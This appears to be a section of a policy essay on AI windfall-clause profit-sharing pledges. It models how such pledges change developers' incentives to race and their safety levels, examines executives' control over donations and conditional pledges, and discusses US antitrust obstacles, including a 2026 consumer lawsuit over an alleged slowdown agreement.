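The leader therefore chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The clause adds two numbers: the share of the prize that the winner donates, and donation enmity, which measures how bad a developer considers the donation compared with disaster. A developer with a donation enmity of 0.2 values money given to the chosen causes 80% as much as money it keeps.

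If everyone signs, a developer loses less by coming second, because part of the prize goes to causes it also values. Its enmity therefore shrinks to:

effective enmity = enmity × (1 − share pledged) ÷ (1 − share pledged × donation enmity)

If enmity is 0.5, donation enmity is 0.2 and half the prize is pledged, effective enmity is 0.28. The same lead of 0.2 now supports a safety level of 0.72, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%.

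Bova and colleagues find that developers often gain by joining. In their main example, two developers have an enmity of 0.5 and sign before they know who will lead. Without a pledge, each expects a payoff of about 0.58. If they pledge the whole prize, neither gains anything by rushing, so the winner is completely safe and each receives 1 minus its donation enmity. Joining is therefore worthwhile for any donation enmity up to about 0.4. With five developers, the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to about 0.67.

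Developers often have an even stronger reason to join once they know their positions. Bova and colleagues conclude that early signers would rarely want to abandon the clause, although the leader might want to weaken it. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe would gain nothing by joining and would give up part of its prize.

These results depend on the assumption that the clause binds a winner only if every competitor has signed. Each developer therefore compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has. The objection to pledges, however, concerns a race in which only some developers have signed.

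### What happens if only one developer signs

The same model can be extended to that case, although Bova and colleagues do not do so. Let W be what the follower receives from winning safely itself, and L what it receives if the leader wins safely. The follower is indifferent between overtaking the leader and letting it win when:

W × (s − lead) = L × s

Solving for s gives the winner's safety:

s = W × lead ÷ (W − L)

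If nobody signs, W is 1 and L is 0.5. If the follower signs, it donates half the prize when it wins and values that half at 80%, so W falls to 0.9. If the leader signs, the follower values half the prize at 50% and half at 80% when the leader wins, so L rises to 0.65. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Who signs | Winner's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
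| Nobody | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Only the follower | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Only the leader | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

A pledge by the follower makes it less eager to win, which lets the leader take a little more care. A pledge by the leader helps more, because losing then matters less to the follower. In this example, each developer is better off signing whether or not the other signs, so neither needs a promise from its rival.

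That conclusion depends on how much developers value the donations. A leader gains from signing alone only if:

donation enmity < enmity ÷ (1 + enmity)

With an enmity of 0.5, the limit is one third. Above that, the leader gives up more money than the extra safety is worth to it. If the follower dislikes the chosen causes more than it dislikes the leader's victory, the leader's pledge makes the race more dangerous.

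The leader wins in all four cases, but this doesn't show that a pledge is harmless to a signatory's chances. The model fixes each developer's capability before the race, so it leaves out the possibility that signing reduces the funding that helps build that capability.

Suppose signing lowers the leader's capability by 0.06, so its lead falls from 0.2 to 0.14. If only the leader has signed, the winner's safety falls from 0.57 to 0.40, the same as if nobody had signed. Losing 30% of its lead therefore cancels the safety benefit of the leader's pledge, even though the leader still wins. If signing lowers the leader's capability by more than 0.2, the non-signatory takes the lead.

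*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, and each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A firm that slows down therefore falls behind, as a signatory might. But development has no direct cost in this model either, so a firm with less money could race just as fast as a richer one.

### Executives who control the donations

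All of these models treat a donation as a full or partial loss to the winner. But executives who decide where the money goes may see it as a gain. Larks worries in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that a clause could therefore make them race harder.

Consider a chief executive who owns 10% of the company. Without a clause, winning gives them 10% of the profits to spend. If the clause takes half, they keep 5% for themselves and direct another 50% to causes they choose. The clause makes winning more attractive as long as they value control over a donated dollar at more than 10 cents of their own money:

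5 + 50 × 0.10 = 10

The break-even value always equals the executive's stake in the company. A hired chief executive who owns 0.1% would race harder even if they valued each donated dollar at only slightly more than a tenth of a cent.

Larks expects many executives to value that control highly, because they have strong political interests that they could pursue through charity. They also disagree with one another, so each may be desperate to stop a rival from directing trillions of dollars. A clause also reduces the consolation for losing, because a defeated executive who owns shares in the winner, perhaps through a retirement fund, would receive less from them.

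The Armstrong model can represent this worry. Suppose both developers sign, and each values its own donations as much as profit but considers its rival's donations 80% as bad as disaster. With the other numbers unchanged, the winner's safety is 0.31, compared with 0.40 if neither had signed. The clause makes this race more dangerous because who benefits from the donations depends on who wins.

One commenter replied that the 2020 proposal describes a trust that the developer does not control, so the chief executive would not direct the money. Larks answered that no developer appeared to have set up such a trust in legally binding form, and that even if one did, the developer's managers would probably have a lot of say over who ran the trust. Larks also thought oversight by the company's board would prevent only the worst abuses, because technology founders often dominate their boards.

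Anthropic's control of its own fund partly supports the argument. The fund's stake is far smaller than the half of profits in Larks's example, but the company could still direct tens of billions of dollars. If an independent board with fixed purposes controlled the fund instead, Anthropic's managers would have less incentive to race for that influence.

Larks's preferred remedy is to choose the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every developer. Executives would then have much less reason to care who won, because the donations would go to the same people regardless. Equal cash payments to everyone in the world would meet this condition, though Larks notes they could be hard to organise. A trust that one company designs alone is only a partial remedy, because it stops that company's managers from choosing the causes, but rivals may still dislike the causes it supports.

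### Pledges that depend on rivals signing

A developer can make its pledge conditional so that it isn't bound alone. Bova and colleagues draw on research into assurance contracts, in which people agree to contribute only if enough others do. Under their version, no developer owes anything until all its competitors have signed, so signing early doesn't put it at a disadvantage. A developer that refuses to sign doesn't gain an advantage over the others either, because a single refusal releases everyone.

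For the same reason, the pledge may never take effect. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is only 33%. A developer that expects to win easily can block the agreement, and so can one in a country whose government opposes it. The public would then get nothing, even if the other four were willing to sign.

Lowering the threshold to four of the five companies raises the chance that the pledge takes effect to 74%, but it allows one company to hold out. If exactly four sign and each pledges a tenth of the prize, the holdout's chance of winning in the simplest contest rises from 20% to 26.5%, while each signatory's falls to 18.4%.

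The contract also has to define a competitor. If the definition covers only today's leading companies, a new rival could enter the race without any obligation. If a new rival's refusal to sign cancels the pledge, a signatory nearing a windfall would have a reason to welcome such a rival. Companies could agree to stay bound even if later entrants refuse, but they would then accept some of the risk that the condition was supposed to remove.

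Gan's results show why supporters of a slower race want everyone to take part. If one of three labs limits research to 10% of its computing, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 46%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%, whereas it would fall to 52% if all three obeyed the same limit. By Gan's formula, the lab that slowed down alone would finish almost ten months after its rivals, and its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 19%. This limit applies to research rather than profits, but a pledge that makes one developer race less eagerly has the same weakness.

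### The antitrust problem

An agreement that depends on rivals' promises may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that jointly promise to donate part of their profits are not fixing prices or limiting what they sell, but supporters hope that a common clause will make them race less hard, and customers could argue that this deprives them of better products. Making the investors in all the AI companies the beneficiaries, one of Larks's suggestions, would be especially risky because it would give each company's owners a stake in its rivals' success. Larks says this would probably violate antitrust law.

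A lawsuit over a proposed slowdown shows the danger. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs say the agreement would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions. They want triple damages and a court order.

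The consumers rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret minutes, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an essay that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance.

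These are allegations, and they concern the pace of development, not donations. But a conditional pledge works by announcing what a company will do if its rivals do the same. If a court accepted that such an exchange of public statements could form an illegal agreement, the written terms of a conditional pledge would be even clearer evidence of one. A company that pledges unconditionally on its own avoids this problem but takes on the handicap that the condition would have removed.

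AI companies have asked the government for antitrust exemptions, with little encouragement so far. Senators sought to add one to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October, the Trump administration was calling the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), which implies that established companies would use it to keep out new competitors.

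Antitrust specialists are also wary of exemptions, but many think companies have other options. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Many would welcome official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

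Good intentions might not protect a joint pledge. Another respondent to the Chamber argued that agencies should not weigh a loss of competition against other kinds of benefits, and that a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers arguably forbids it. On that view, companies would have to defend an agreement by showing that it did not significantly weaken competition or that it improved competition in some way. Showing that it made AI safer or gave the public a share of the profits would not be enough.

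This is a problem for supporters, because the strongest safety argument for a common clause is that developers would compete less fiercely. A pledge that left developers' incentives unchanged, such as a gift of shares with fixed beneficiaries, would be easier to defend under antitrust law but would do less to slow the race. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring every large developer to share its profits, but profit-sharing would then be a tax rather than a voluntary pledge.
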